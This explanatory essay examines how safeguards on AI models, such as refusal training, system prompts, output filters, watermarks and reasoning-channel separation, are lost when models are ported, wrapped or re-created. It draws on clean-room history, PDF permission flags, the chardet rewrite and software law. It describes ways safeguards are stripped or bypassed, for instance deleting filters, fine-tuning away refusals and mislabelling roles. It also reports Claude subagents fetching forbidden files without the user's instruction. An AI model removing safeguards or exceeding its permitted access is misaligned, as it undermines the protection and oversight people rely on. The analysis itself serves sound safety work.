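# Why safeguards tied to reference code fail once models are independently reimplemented

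## Where a model's safeguards sit: weights, code and service

A safeguard on an AI model is any measure meant to prevent or limit harmful uses or outputs, or to make them traceable. Developers build some safeguards into the model itself during training, some into the program that runs it, and some into the servers through which customers reach it. People who adopt a published model often rewrite the program to run the model on other hardware or inside another product. The new program lacks the old one's safeguards unless somebody writes them again, so a model can lose safeguards without being attacked.

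When nobody sets out to remove a model's safeguards, which ones survive a given kind of rewriting depends mostly on whether they sit in its weights, its code or the service around it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer distributes them as a file that any compatible program can load. For gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, the file holds 116.8 billion numbers and takes up 60.8 GiB, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Running the model also requires inference code, a program that prepares an input, applies the weights to it and turns the result into an output. Reference code is the inference code that the developer publishes with the model as an example of how to run it. A service is a model that runs on an operator's computers and that people use over a network, so the operator sees each request.

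An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, does not require developers to release anything else. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. That code only has to produce the model's raw probabilities, so a developer could meet the stricter definition without publishing any filters.

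### One request, step by step

When someone types a question x into a chat program that runs gpt-oss-120b on a local computer, the program first adds a system message in front of it, with settings such as how much the model should reason. It also labels each message with its author's role. OpenAI calls this layout the harmony format. The program then splits everything into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. All of this preparation is pre(x).

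The next part is the model itself, f_W. The architecture, f, is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, arranged in 36 layers in gpt-oss-120b. The weights, W, are the constants used in those operations. The same f with a different W is a different model. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

The remaining code, post, picks a token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs f_W again, until the model produces an end marker. It also turns the tokens back into readable text, separates the model's working from its answer, and applies whatever checks the programmer has put there. The user reads the final output, y:

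y = post(f_W(pre(x)))

The formula does not show the loop. It also treats f as given, although f is itself code that every new program has to implement, and two implementations agree only approximately. Neither simplification matters much for identifying where the safeguards sit.

A service runs the same chain, but its operator can act before and after it. The operator can check who is asking, log the exchange, and refuse the next request based on the log. The formula cannot represent these steps because its input is only a text, with no user identity or request history attached.

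### Which safeguard goes where

Two common safeguards, filtered training data and refusal training, are in a model's weights. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the text on which it trained gpt-oss. It also taught gpt-oss to decline a wide range of requests through deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards of this kind as "baked into the model parameters", and anyone who copies the weights copies these safeguards too.

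Default prompts are part of preprocessing. Anthropic's consumer apps place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, at the start of every conversation with its Claude models. Some of those instructions are plainly safeguards. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a much longer section on child safety and a new rule against giving precise diet or exercise figures to users who show signs of disordered eating. In September he compared the prompts of two later models and found new paragraphs on copyrighted text and on the synthesis of illegal drugs (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*).

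These instructions apply only in the apps. Anthropic notes in *System prompts*, a documentation page, that its updates to the prompt "do not apply to the Claude API", the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the same models. A programmer who builds on the API gets W without the app's version of pre. Copying the published prompt would only partly close the gap, since Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

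Claude may well refuse to give out drug recipes over the API too, because the weights may carry the same rule as the prompt. The text of a prompt doesn't show which of its instructions are redundant. Rules can also move between the prompt and the weights. Anthropic dropped an instruction about Claude's writing style from the Opus 4.7 prompt, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer needed it. If he is right, a behaviour that used to depend on the prompt (pre) had moved into the weights (W).

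Output filters and added watermarks are post-processing steps. A filter checks the finished result and blocks it if it breaks a rule. OpenAI describes a monitor for its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 that checks all text and images going in, and the final picture before the user sees it. A watermark is a faint pattern that lets a detector recognise AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues explain that it usually takes the form of slight biases in word choice in text, and slight patterns over the pixels in images. Tse and colleagues point out that companies serving a model through an API can add such marks as they run it, while people can run an open-weight model locally without them. The best-known release with both a filter and a watermark in its reference code is the image generator Stable Diffusion.

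Some post-processing code acts as a safeguard even though it doesn't look like one. The harmony format sends the model's reasoning to one channel and its answer to another. OpenAI deliberately did not train the reasoning to look acceptable, so that researchers could monitor it for misbehaviour. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI tells developers not to show the reasoning directly to users, since it may contain harmful content. The few lines of code that separate the channels therefore help protect users, and a programmer who prints everything the model produces, perhaps while debugging, removes that protection.

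Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer sit in the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists three that a developer can run behind an API: identity checks, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of usage rules. Anthropic, for example, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 of the bans (Anthropic, 2026). A developer can also use account checks to restrict who gets a model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to organisations that have passed one of the company's verification programs.

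Several safeguards need two layers at once and are easy to misjudge. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by author, with the system message above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. The ranking is in W, but it works only if pre labels the authors correctly. If new code puts the user's text in the developer's slot, that text gets the developer's rank. OpenAI's hosted model GPT-6 Astra has a similar split between W and the service. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to be able to refuse more cautiously when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. That ability is in W, but someone who monitors accounts has to supply the flag.

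Licences and statutes are not part of the chain. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence together with a usage policy, and Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models. These terms bind people but do not affect the computation, so f_W gives the same result whether or not the user has complied with the licence. Similarly, a statute can oblige a company to install a filter, but the filter does not exist until someone at the company writes the code.

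### Three kinds of reimplementation

Reimplementation is the general word for rebuilding some part of this chain. It takes three forms, which replace different parts.

A port is new inference code, in another language or framework, that runs the same weights. One example is *ds4.c*, which runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, on Apple's Metal graphics system. The programmer antirez, who wrote it, describes it as having its own loading, prompt rendering and server code. It was written because the engines that fully supported the model required Nvidia hardware, which Macs lack.

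People usually run open-weight models on code that the developer didn't write. OpenAI published reference code for gpt-oss in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, and for Metal, but the README of *gpt-oss* describes these programs as largely educational and "not expected to be run in production". Before the launch, OpenAI arranged support in outside engines and platforms, including vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. So OpenAI planned for most people to run gpt-oss on other people's code, and any safeguard that existed only in the reference code would have reached very few of them.

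A wrapper is an application or client built around a model or its API, without any change to the model. *Claw Code* is one: its author presents it as a clean-room rewrite, made without copying any proprietary source, of the program that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code uses to give the model tools and carry out its commands. A wrapper adds an outer layer to the chain. If S is everything the service does with a request, the user of a wrapper gets

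y = post′(S(pre′(x)))

where pre′ and post′ are the wrapper's own code. Whatever Anthropic does inside S still happens. Whatever the original client did, in its default prompt or in its checks before running a command, happens only if the new client does it as well.

A re-creation is a set of new weights that someone trains from a published description of a model, without the original weights. A laboratory would produce one if it took the architecture of gpt-oss from its model card, with 36 layers and 128 expert sub-networks per layer, and trained a network of the same design on its own data. Even if it downloaded the original weights, the laboratory could not repeat the original training, because full reproduction also needs the datasets and the training code, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. To include the safeguards, it would have to build its own filter for hazardous biology and do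 its own refusal training, but the architecture would work just as well without either.

| Kind | Weights | Code around them | Service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port | same | new | the new operator's, or none |
| Wrapper around an API | same | operator's code stays, client code is new | same |
| Re-creation | new | new | the new operator's, or none |

As a first approximation, a safeguard survives wherever the table has "same" or "stays". This is too simple for safeguards that need two layers, such as the ranking of instructions in gpt-oss. Also, although a port doesn't change the weights (W), the model may behave differently afterward.

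### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Most research on open-weight safety is about people who know about the safeguards and deliberately remove or disable them. Casper and colleagues describe external filters as "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model, and they count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned (trained further) specifically to disable safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that malicious users can delete the parts of the code that prevent harmful use.

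Safeguards can also be lost without anyone deciding to remove them. Someone porting a model writes only the code it needs to run, and may never learn that the original had a filter. Safeguards in the weights can be lost by accident too, even without reimplementation. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's refusals. The line between accident and intent is not always sharp. Some programmers will notice a filter, judge it useless or slow, and leave it out, and from the outside their program will look the same as one written by someone who never knew about the filter.

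In a third case, a port seems to have lost safeguards that were never in the download, because they were part of the developer's service. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some developers will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its API and products. It calls the document a model card rather than a system card because many other parties will build and maintain the systems around the model.

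Whether a filter survives a port matters even though anyone can delete it. Casper and colleagues leave output filters out of their list of open problems for open-weight models partly because they are so easy to remove, which is reasonable when the worry is a determined attacker. Tse and colleagues agree that anyone with the weights can bypass add-on filters, but still see value in them because they help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give other developers a starting point. Those benefits depend on people who would have left the filter on, and a port that omits the filter takes it away from them. These people are probably less dangerous than determined attackers, so each loss matters less, but there are likely to be far more of them. Some of the harm also involves no bad intent, as when a child sees a picture that a filter would have blocked.

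Deliberate removal and accidental loss also need different remedies. A developer needs a tamper-resistant safeguard to counter deliberate removal, and Casper and colleagues think such techniques can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Accidental loss looks easier to address. The developer cannot update other people's programs the way a service operator can update its own service, but someone who left a filter out of a port by oversight has no particular reason to refuse one. A clear note in the documentation might be enough, or a conformance test, which is a fixed set of checks that an independent implementation must pass to count as compatible.

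## How a clean-room rewrite is done and what the specification leaves out

A conformance test protects a filter only if it includes a check for that filter. Programmers have been writing compatible versions of existing software since at least the early 1980s, and their experience suggests that such checks are easy to leave out. One of their methods is clean-room reimplementation, in which people who have never seen a program's code write a new program from a description of what the old one does. This is meant to avoid copyright infringement, since copyright covers a program's text and a programmer who has never read that text can't have copied it.

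### The IBM PC BIOS

IBM built most of its Personal Computer, released in August 1981, from parts and software that anyone could buy. The exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program in a read-only chip that starts the computer and gives other programs a standard way to reach the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM owned the copyright but printed the code in the machine's manual. Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS* quotes David Bradley, an IBM engineer, as saying that the BIOS became a protection mechanism only after the fact, and that it was "easy to work around".

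Rod Canion, a co-founder of the computer maker Compaq, recalls in Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion* that lawsuits shut down a few companies that had copied the code straight from the manual. Compaq's lawyers warned that anybody who had even glanced at the code could taint the whole project.

Compaq therefore split the job between two people. One engineer read IBM's code and wrote a functional specification of what it did. A colleague who had never seen the code then used the specification to write a program from scratch that would do exactly the same things.

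Canion had the idea for a portable computer that would run IBM PC software on 8 January 1982, and Compaq launched the machine that November. The work took nine months, according to the podcast's write-up. This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones* says reverse-engineering the BIOS cost $1 million, though Canion gives no figure in the interview. Compaq sold 53,000 of the computers in the first year. The Computer History Museum credits Columbia, not Compaq, with the first IBM PC clone, and Columbia's engineers also rebuilt the BIOS in a clean room.

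Phoenix Technologies used the same method for a BIOS that it sold to other manufacturers from 1984. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* quotes a description in which the engineers who had read IBM's listings are "contaminated" and those who wrote the new code are "clean". According to a former Phoenix employee on the mailing list classiccmp (2004), the company even looked for programmers who had never written code for the IBM PC's processor family. It found some who knew a Texas Instruments chip, and their code apparently looked odd. Other accounts mention only one such programmer.

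In this arrangement the two sides exchange only specifications. If the clean engineers find a gap, they describe it, and the other side answers with more specification, according to a trade-press account reproduced on Retrocomputing Stack Exchange. Phoenix kept a record of the exchanges between its two groups, which it could have used to show that no code had passed between them if IBM had sued.

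### What a compatibility test misses

The former Phoenix employee recalled that the specification covered call points (the places where other programs enter the BIOS), character tables, and interrupt vectors, which hold the addresses the processor jumps to on events such as a key press. Other programs rely on all of these, and Compaq's test also focused on what other programs need. Canion describes a "bull-headed commitment to making all the software run", and guesses that competitors stopped short of full compatibility because it was hard and they were in a hurry.

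This sort of test is very good at finding missing functions but much worse at finding missing restrictions. If the new BIOS lacks a disk routine, some program will crash and an engineer will find out why. But suppose the original BIOS had refused requests to wipe a disk without confirmation. Programs on sale would not make such requests, because they never worked. Those programs would run just as well on a BIOS that accepted the requests, so the rewrite would pass.

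Let O be the original program, N the new one and T the set of inputs in the tests. N passes if N(t) = O(t) for every t in T. If a safeguard changes O's output only for inputs in some set D, and T contains no member of D, then N passes with or without the safeguard. To catch the omission, someone has to write a test that submits a forbidden request and checks for a refusal. A missing safeguard that changes every output slightly, such as a watermark, can also go undetected if the tests allow small differences between N(t) and O(t).

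Some restrictions can survive the rewrite. The engineer who reads the original code may notice a refusal and put it in the specification. Other programs also depend on some restrictions. For instance, a program may wait for an error message when a disk is write-protected, and malfunction if the message never comes. The restrictions at risk are the ones that no calling program needs. Questions between the two teams are unlikely to reveal these, because the clean engineers mostly ask about gaps that get in their way and aren't allowed to look at the original code to see what else is there.

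### PDF permission flags

For the BIOS this is mostly a thought experiment. The PDF format is a real case, and a more awkward one, because its specification does describe the restriction.

An author who encrypts a PDF can set two passwords. The user password opens the document, while the owner password serves only to change its security settings (PDF Association slides, 2017). The file also stores a number whose binary digits, or bits, stand for different permissions and are called permission flags. 7-PDF's *PDF Security and Permissions* reproduces the table from Adobe's reference manual, in which bit 3 is for printing, bit 4 for changing the contents and bit 5 for copying text and graphics. A 1 grants the permission and a 0 withholds it.

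A PDF's permission flags record what the author wants to allow, but the format cannot enforce them. A reader program must decrypt a page to show it, and it then has everything it needs to print the page or copy its text. Encryption can keep out people without the password, but it does not control what a program does after opening the file. PDFlib's *Permission Restrictions* quotes the ISO standard for PDF as stating that there is "nothing inherent in PDF encryption that enforces the document permissions".

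Adobe therefore left enforcement to whoever writes the reader. In version 1.6 of its PDF Reference, it expects developers to "respect the intent of the document creator" by restricting what users can do. Clark (2005), a Red Hat employee, quoted that line on a mailing list to explain why the free reader Evince was going to follow the flags. He argued that authors' wishes deserved respect and that a setting would let users ignore the flags. He was answering a colleague who worried about users' freedom and accessibility, and he conceded that, as far as he knew, the flag against copying also kept screen readers from extracting the text, so a developer could have a good reason to leave the restriction out.

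The developer of xpdf, an older free reader, had also chosen to follow the flags. Langley (2001) asked Debian, a free software distribution, to remove this behaviour from its copy, and called the copy protection a joke. The Debian maintainer pointed to a statement by xpdf's developer, who thought it would be "very hypocritical" to ask people to honour his own licence while helping them bypass another author's restrictions. The maintainer would apply the patch only if a majority on Debian's mailing lists wanted it.

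By 2009, PDF readers that enforced the flags were unusual. Linux Today's *Okular, Debian, and copy restrictions*, an extract from an article on the news site LWN, reported that developers of free applications had mostly not got around to implementing them, even though the PDF library poppler made it possible. Okular enforced them by default. A Debian user who tried to copy text got the message "Copy forbidden by DRM" (digital rights management) and filed a bug report. In *Bug#531221*, Okular's maintainer, Toscano (2009), replied that the permissions were a feature of the format, that companies might use them to prevent leaks, and that anyone who objected could change a setting.

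Firefox's built-in viewer, by contrast, ignores the flags by default, and turning enforcement on only blocks copying, according to an answer in Mozilla Support's *PDF Security Settings are being ignored by Firefox*. When the questioner asked why Mozilla had decided this, the respondent suggested that perhaps there was no reason beyond "why should we implement it anyway". Matsuura, in *"Content Copying" Document Restriction is not effective*, complained that the default breaks a relationship of trust with the people who create PDFs. Mozilla does give administrators a policy setting that makes the viewer honour permissions, which at least serves the corporate use that Toscano had in mind. Commercial developers have also differed. The PDF reader Drawboard has complied with the restrictions only since September 2024, according to its *PDF document restrictions*.

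Most of these developers knew about the flags, and some had a library that supported them, but they had no bug to fix, because a reader that ignores the flags still opens and displays every PDF correctly. Its users have little reason to complain, whereas Okular's users complained because Okular obeyed the flags. PDF authors do lose something when a reader ignores the flags, but they usually don't know which program a recipient is using.

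The flags survive every rewrite in the sense that they come with the file. But like the ranking of instructions in gpt-oss, they work only if the surrounding code handles them correctly.

### The five-day rewrite of chardet

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with limited supervision, have made rewriting software much less work. A well-documented case is chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla and released it under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to be distributed under the same terms. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard says that the licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and that the old design could no longer be made more accurate without becoming slower. In early March 2026 he released version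 7.0.0, a complete rewrite under the permissive MIT licence. He later switched to the even more permissive 0BSD licence.

Blanchard's logged sessions with Anthropic's Claude start on 25 February, and the rewrite took five days. He thinks it would have taken him months alone, at best. He began by typing 13 requirements on his phone, including that the library keep its name and public interface, use no GPL or LGPL code, detect encodings accurately and run fast. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, noticed that the detailed plan then started with the tests and went on to the replacement code.

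Blanchard calls his rewrite of chardet an approximation of a clean room. He wrote the specification, and Claude wrote the code in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old source. But Blanchard had worked on that source for over a decade, and Claude's training data included it. When he asked Claude to describe chardet's design from memory, it described the architecture thoroughly but made several errors and invented some names.

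The separation from the old files also broke down. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helper processes that handle part of a task) tried to explore the old repository, but Blanchard refused permission. He later sent Claude to a few old files that he had written mostly or entirely himself. Then, on 27 February, subagents fetched two files without his instruction to check how some old parameters behaved. One was about 567 lines long and contained design patterns from the Mozilla era. Claude had already finished the detection engine by then, which limits the damage. Phoenix kept records to prove that its separation had held, whereas Blanchard's published transcripts show where his failed.

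Blanchard bases his case for independence on the finished code instead. He compared versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that disregards variable names and formatting. It found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%, while most earlier pairs of consecutive versions averaged above 80%. The three matches were small fragments such as import statements. Version 6.0.0 still had 1,207 lines by Pilgrim, and version 7.0.0 has none. The design also changed from dozens of detectors running in parallel, each keeping its own running score, to 12 stages that process the text in sequence. Blanchard sees clean-room procedure as a way to ensure that new code is independent, and he thinks measuring the code can establish the same thing.

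Pilgrim, who had left the public internet in 2011, returned to object. In the complaint, which Willison quotes, he argues that the maintainers' claim of a complete rewrite is irrelevant because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". He adds that using "a fancy code generator" gives them no additional rights.

The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that translating chardet into the programming language Lisp would also produce low scores, yet most people would still consider the result derived from the original. Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is a better answer to Pilgrim, because a translation would have kept the old design. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring that licence here, but no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

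For anyone who values the LGPL's terms, the licence was a protective feature, and the rewritten chardet lacks it but otherwise works as a drop-in replacement. Blanchard dropped the licence on purpose, but other programs would not have failed if he had dropped it by mistake either, because they don't need chardet to have a particular licence in order to run. Faults in the parts they do use can make those programs fail. For example, the code for compatibility with the old parameters had bugs, which took weeks to fix.

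Blanchard kept the name so that users of chardet, which has over 130 million downloads a month, would get the faster version automatically with their next update. If a rewrite like this left out a safeguard, the version without it would reach users just as quickly.

### ArtCraft and the falling cost of rewriting

Compaq needed venture capital, expert lawyers and nine months to produce a whole computer, so its effort is only loosely comparable to the chardet rewrite. Blanchard's 12 years of experience with the library must also have saved him a lot of time. Still, he did the work around a full-time job. Willison says that a clean-room rewrite traditionally took several teams of engineers weeks or months, and that coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

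Willison also quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who asks what will become of software if people can "re-implement it from test suites alone". For safeguards, that possibility seems more important than the speed. One engineer at Compaq had to read IBM's code, and so had a chance of noticing any refusal in it. If a test suite replaces the specification, nobody has to read the original, and a safeguard without a test would be carried over only by chance. With agents, a developer who listed a filter as a requirement would probably get one for little extra effort, but would have to know that the original had one.

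People may not adopt a rewrite even if it was cheap to produce. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker thinks a clean room is rarely a real solution for someone who only wants to escape a licence, because other people have to trust the new version enough to use it, and maintaining a separate version almost always costs more than complying with the licence. She considers chardet more complicated, since Blanchard also wanted better performance.

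ArtCraft is more ambitious than chardet and much less well documented. The legal scholar Guadamuz wrote in *Recreating Adobe* (9 October 2026) that the developer Brandon Thomas had reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven of Adobe's creative applications in Rust. The project presents them as clean-room reimplementations based on public specifications and observation of how Adobe's software works. Its image tool, PhotoCraft, uses Adobe's published specification for the PSD file format.

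According to Guadamuz, nobody outside the project knew at that point how much of the code Claude had generated, how much Thomas had guided it, or whether the clean-room claim would stand up to scrutiny. It was also unclear how long the work had taken. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, just over two weeks earlier, and Guadamuz says only that finishing in that time would prove some amazing capabilities. He also asked the model about the issue in general, and it replied that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. So even a complete record of what Thomas showed Claude would not settle whether the output was clean.

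A developer who works from observation can also miss safeguards because the only ways to discover from the outside that a program refuses something are to try it or to read about it. Someone recreating seven large applications will probably start with what people do every day. A file-format specification doesn't help much, because it describes how to read and write the files, not what the original program refuses to do with them.

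## Which legal obligations reach someone who rewrites the code

A developer whose filter is left out of someone else's rewrite has the weakest legal claim against a programmer who wrote a compatible program from public descriptions, copied none of the original code and agreed to no terms. Most of the legal tools that software companies use set conditions on something the programmer needs, such as permission to copy, a secret key or a brand name, so they fail when the programmer can do without it.

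### Copyright covers the text, not the function

Copyright lets an author stop others from copying, adapting or distributing a work, but leaving out a filter is none of these. Copyright could help the developer only indirectly, if the programmer had to copy some other part of the program and the developer made including the filter a condition of permission to copy it.

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act limits how often that happens. It denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" and the like, as the Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) explains. The rule goes back to Baker v. Selden, an 1880 Supreme Court case about a book describing an accounting system. The copyright covered the book's description, but anyone could use the system. Under the related merger doctrine, when there are only a few ways to express an idea, copyright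 doesn't protect those expressions either.

The rule keeps copyright from replacing patents. To get a monopoly on how something works, an inventor has to show that it is new and not obvious, and the patent lasts about 20 years. Copyright is automatic and lasts much longer, so if it covered function, hardly anyone would apply for a software patent. Under the rule, anyone may use or ignore a safeguard method such as "check every picture and blank out the ones that score too high."

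A federal appeals court in New York applied this reasoning to a rewrite in Computer Associates v. Altai (1992). A programmer had brought source code from Computer Associates to his new employer, Altai, and used it for about 30% of a product. When Altai found out, it had eight other programmers rewrite those parts without access to the code. The court excluded elements required by efficiency, compatibility or the task itself, and compared only the rest. It found that the new version did not infringe, though Altai had to pay damages for the old one.

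The leading European case is *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SAS Institute sold statistical analysis software, and its customers wrote scripts in the SAS language. World Programming wrote a rival program to run those scripts and tried, with a few minor exceptions, to match SAS's output for the same input. Nobody had established that World Programming had seen or copied SAS's source code. The CJEU ruled that copyright in computer programs does not cover a program's functionality, programming language or data file format, because these are not forms of expression.

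This holding about independent writing is broad, but it has limits. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Decrypting the code* (2012) notes that the court left open whether a language or file format might qualify for ordinary copyright as a work in its own right. World Programming could also infringe by copying the wording of SAS's manuals. But the judgment left it free to reproduce SAS's functions and did not require it to reproduce all of them.

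### Copying on the way to a compatible program

In the best-known American cases, the defendants had copied something, and the courts had to decide whether the copying was fair use. To decide this, courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. A programmer who copied nothing doesn't need this defence, but the cases also determine how a programmer may find out what the original does.

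In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), the game publisher Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges, translated the machine code into readable form (disassembly), and worked out what a game needed to run. They wrote this up in a manual that, by their account, contained only functional descriptions, and Accolade used it to make its games.

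The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Sega that disassembly meant copying whole programs, but held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason for it and no other way to reach the unprotected parts. A clean room would not have avoided the copying, since somebody had to disassemble the code before anyone could write the specification. The court did not decide whether Accolade's finished games infringed.

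One episode in the case resembles the problem of lost safeguards. Accolade's engineers noticed a short piece of code in every Sega game that seemed to do nothing, and games ran without it. One engineer wrote in a memo that some future Sega device might require it. Sega then showed a new console that searched each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A, and Accolade's game *Ishido* would not run on it. Accolade copied the code, 20 to 25 bytes, into its later games only after that failure.

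The same court went further in *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation* (2000). Connectix sold a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. While developing it, engineers repeatedly copied the console's BIOS to watch how it worked, and they disassembled parts of it. Sony argued that fewer copies would have been enough. The Ninth Circuit replied that only the method had to be necessary, not each copy. Mondaq's *Copyright Law* reads the case as extending the Sega ruling to copying that was not technically necessary.

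Connectix's final product contained none of Sony's code, and Sony did not claim otherwise, so this case, too, was about copies made during development. In both cases the court said the console maker would need a patent to get a monopoly on function, and neither company had a relevant one.

In Google v. Oracle (2021), the copied code stayed in the finished product. When Google built Android, it copied roughly 11,500 lines of declaring code from the Java platform, or 0.4% of the Java code at issue. Declaring code names and organizes the tasks Java can perform so that programmers can call them. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out the tasks. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc*, the Court reasoned that declaring code is bound up with ideas that copyright does not protect,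 and that Google took only what it needed to let programmers use their existing skills on a new platform.

In Google v. Oracle, the Court assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covers declaring code. Justice Thomas, dissenting, would have held that it does. The majority placed implementing code, which Google had written itself, closer to the core of copyright. Someone porting a model might be in a similar position if they copied function names so that existing programs still work and wrote everything else from scratch. The filter would normally be in the part they wrote, and the case gives the original developer no way to require them to include it.

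### Conditions and promises in a licence

A software licence is permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. Some of its terms are conditions, which limit that permission, so a user who breaks one is copying without permission and infringes copyright. Other terms are covenants, which are only promises. A user who breaks a covenant can face a claim for breach of contract but still has permission to copy.

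A safeguard is easier to enforce through copyright than through contract. A court can stop an infringer with an injunction and, for registered works, award damages without proof of loss. For breach of contract, the developer usually has to prove a financial loss, which is difficult if the software was free and the people harmed are strangers. The developer can also bring an infringement claim against later copiers who never agreed to the contract.

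Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) was about free software for model railways. The software's licence let people copy and modify the files "provided that" they met requirements such as describing their changes. Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without including the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The trial court treated the requirements as promises, but the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that they were conditions, partly because "provided that" normally introduces a condition in California contract law.

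Wording a license term as a condition doesn't always make it one. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its users, which Blizzard's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used the bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright. A term counts as a condition only if breaking it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A ban on making modified versions of the game would qualify, unlike a ban on harassing other players. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

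Suppose a licence lets anyone copy and modify some reference code "provided that the output filter stays on". A company that deletes the filter and distributes the result is using a protected work in ways the licence doesn't permit, so a court would probably treat the clause as a condition. A user who runs the code unmodified and turns the filter off in the settings looks more like a World of Warcraft player using a bot. The developer could argue that running a program copies it into the computer's memory, but that was also true of the game. No court has yet ruled on a clause of this kind for an AI model.

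A programmer who writes new inference code without copying the old code doesn't need the permission its licence grants, so the licence's conditions don't bind them, however well drafted. They still need the model's weights, which may have their own licence.

### Contracts, secrets and patents

In both the United States and Europe, a contract binds only the people who agree to it. World Programming had clicked through a licence for SAS's Learning Edition that prohibited reverse engineering. SAS also sued it in the United States, where a federal appeals court in 2017 upheld a $79 million judgment against it for breach of contract and fraud. People have more freedom to study a program under European law, because the directive that the CJEU applied gives lawful users a right to observe, study and test how the program works, and voids contract terms that take this right away.

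Trade secret law helps even less. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as lawful ways to learn a secret, and published reference code isn't secret. But a programmer must get the information honestly. In Atari v. Nintendo (1992), Atari's lawyers had obtained Nintendo's source code from the Copyright Office under false pretences. *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* (Tener, 1993) explains that Atari's reverse engineering would have been fair use if not for this deception.

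A patent can apply to someone who rewrites the code, because a person can infringe it without having heard of it or seen the inventor's code. But a patent on a watermarking method only lets its owner stop people from using the method, so it doesn't apply to someone who leaves the watermark out. To require a safeguard, a developer would need a patent on something that every working version must do, such as a step in the model's architecture, and would have to license it only to people who include the safeguard. That might work, but patents are national, expensive and temporary, and American courts have rejected many software patents as abstract ideas since a Supreme Court ruling in 2014. The Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss already gives users a patent licence without requiring them to include a safeguard.

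### Java and its compatibility test

Sun Microsystems, which created Java, combined several of these tools. It wanted every version of Java to run the same programs, so it required licensees to pass its test suite. Those that passed could use the Java Compatible logo.

Microsoft signed such a licence in 1996 and then shipped a version of Java that failed Sun's tests. Sun sued for copyright infringement and won an early injunction, but in 1999 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because the trial court had not decided whether compatibility was a condition of the licence or a promise. The trial court then ruled that it was a promise. Sun won a new injunction under unfair competition law, and the companies settled in 2001. Sun therefore had trouble using copyright to enforce a duty to pass tests, even against a company that had signed its licence and copied its code.

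The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, had not signed such a product licence. In 2005 it started Harmony, an independent version of Java under Apache's permissive licence. Apache needed Sun's test suite to show that Harmony was compatible, and passing the tests would also have given Apache a licence to Sun's patents and other rights in the Java specification. Sun offered the suite on terms that restricted the kinds of devices on which people could use the tested software. In a 2007 open letter, Apache said it could not accept such limits because its own licence lets people use its software for any purpose.

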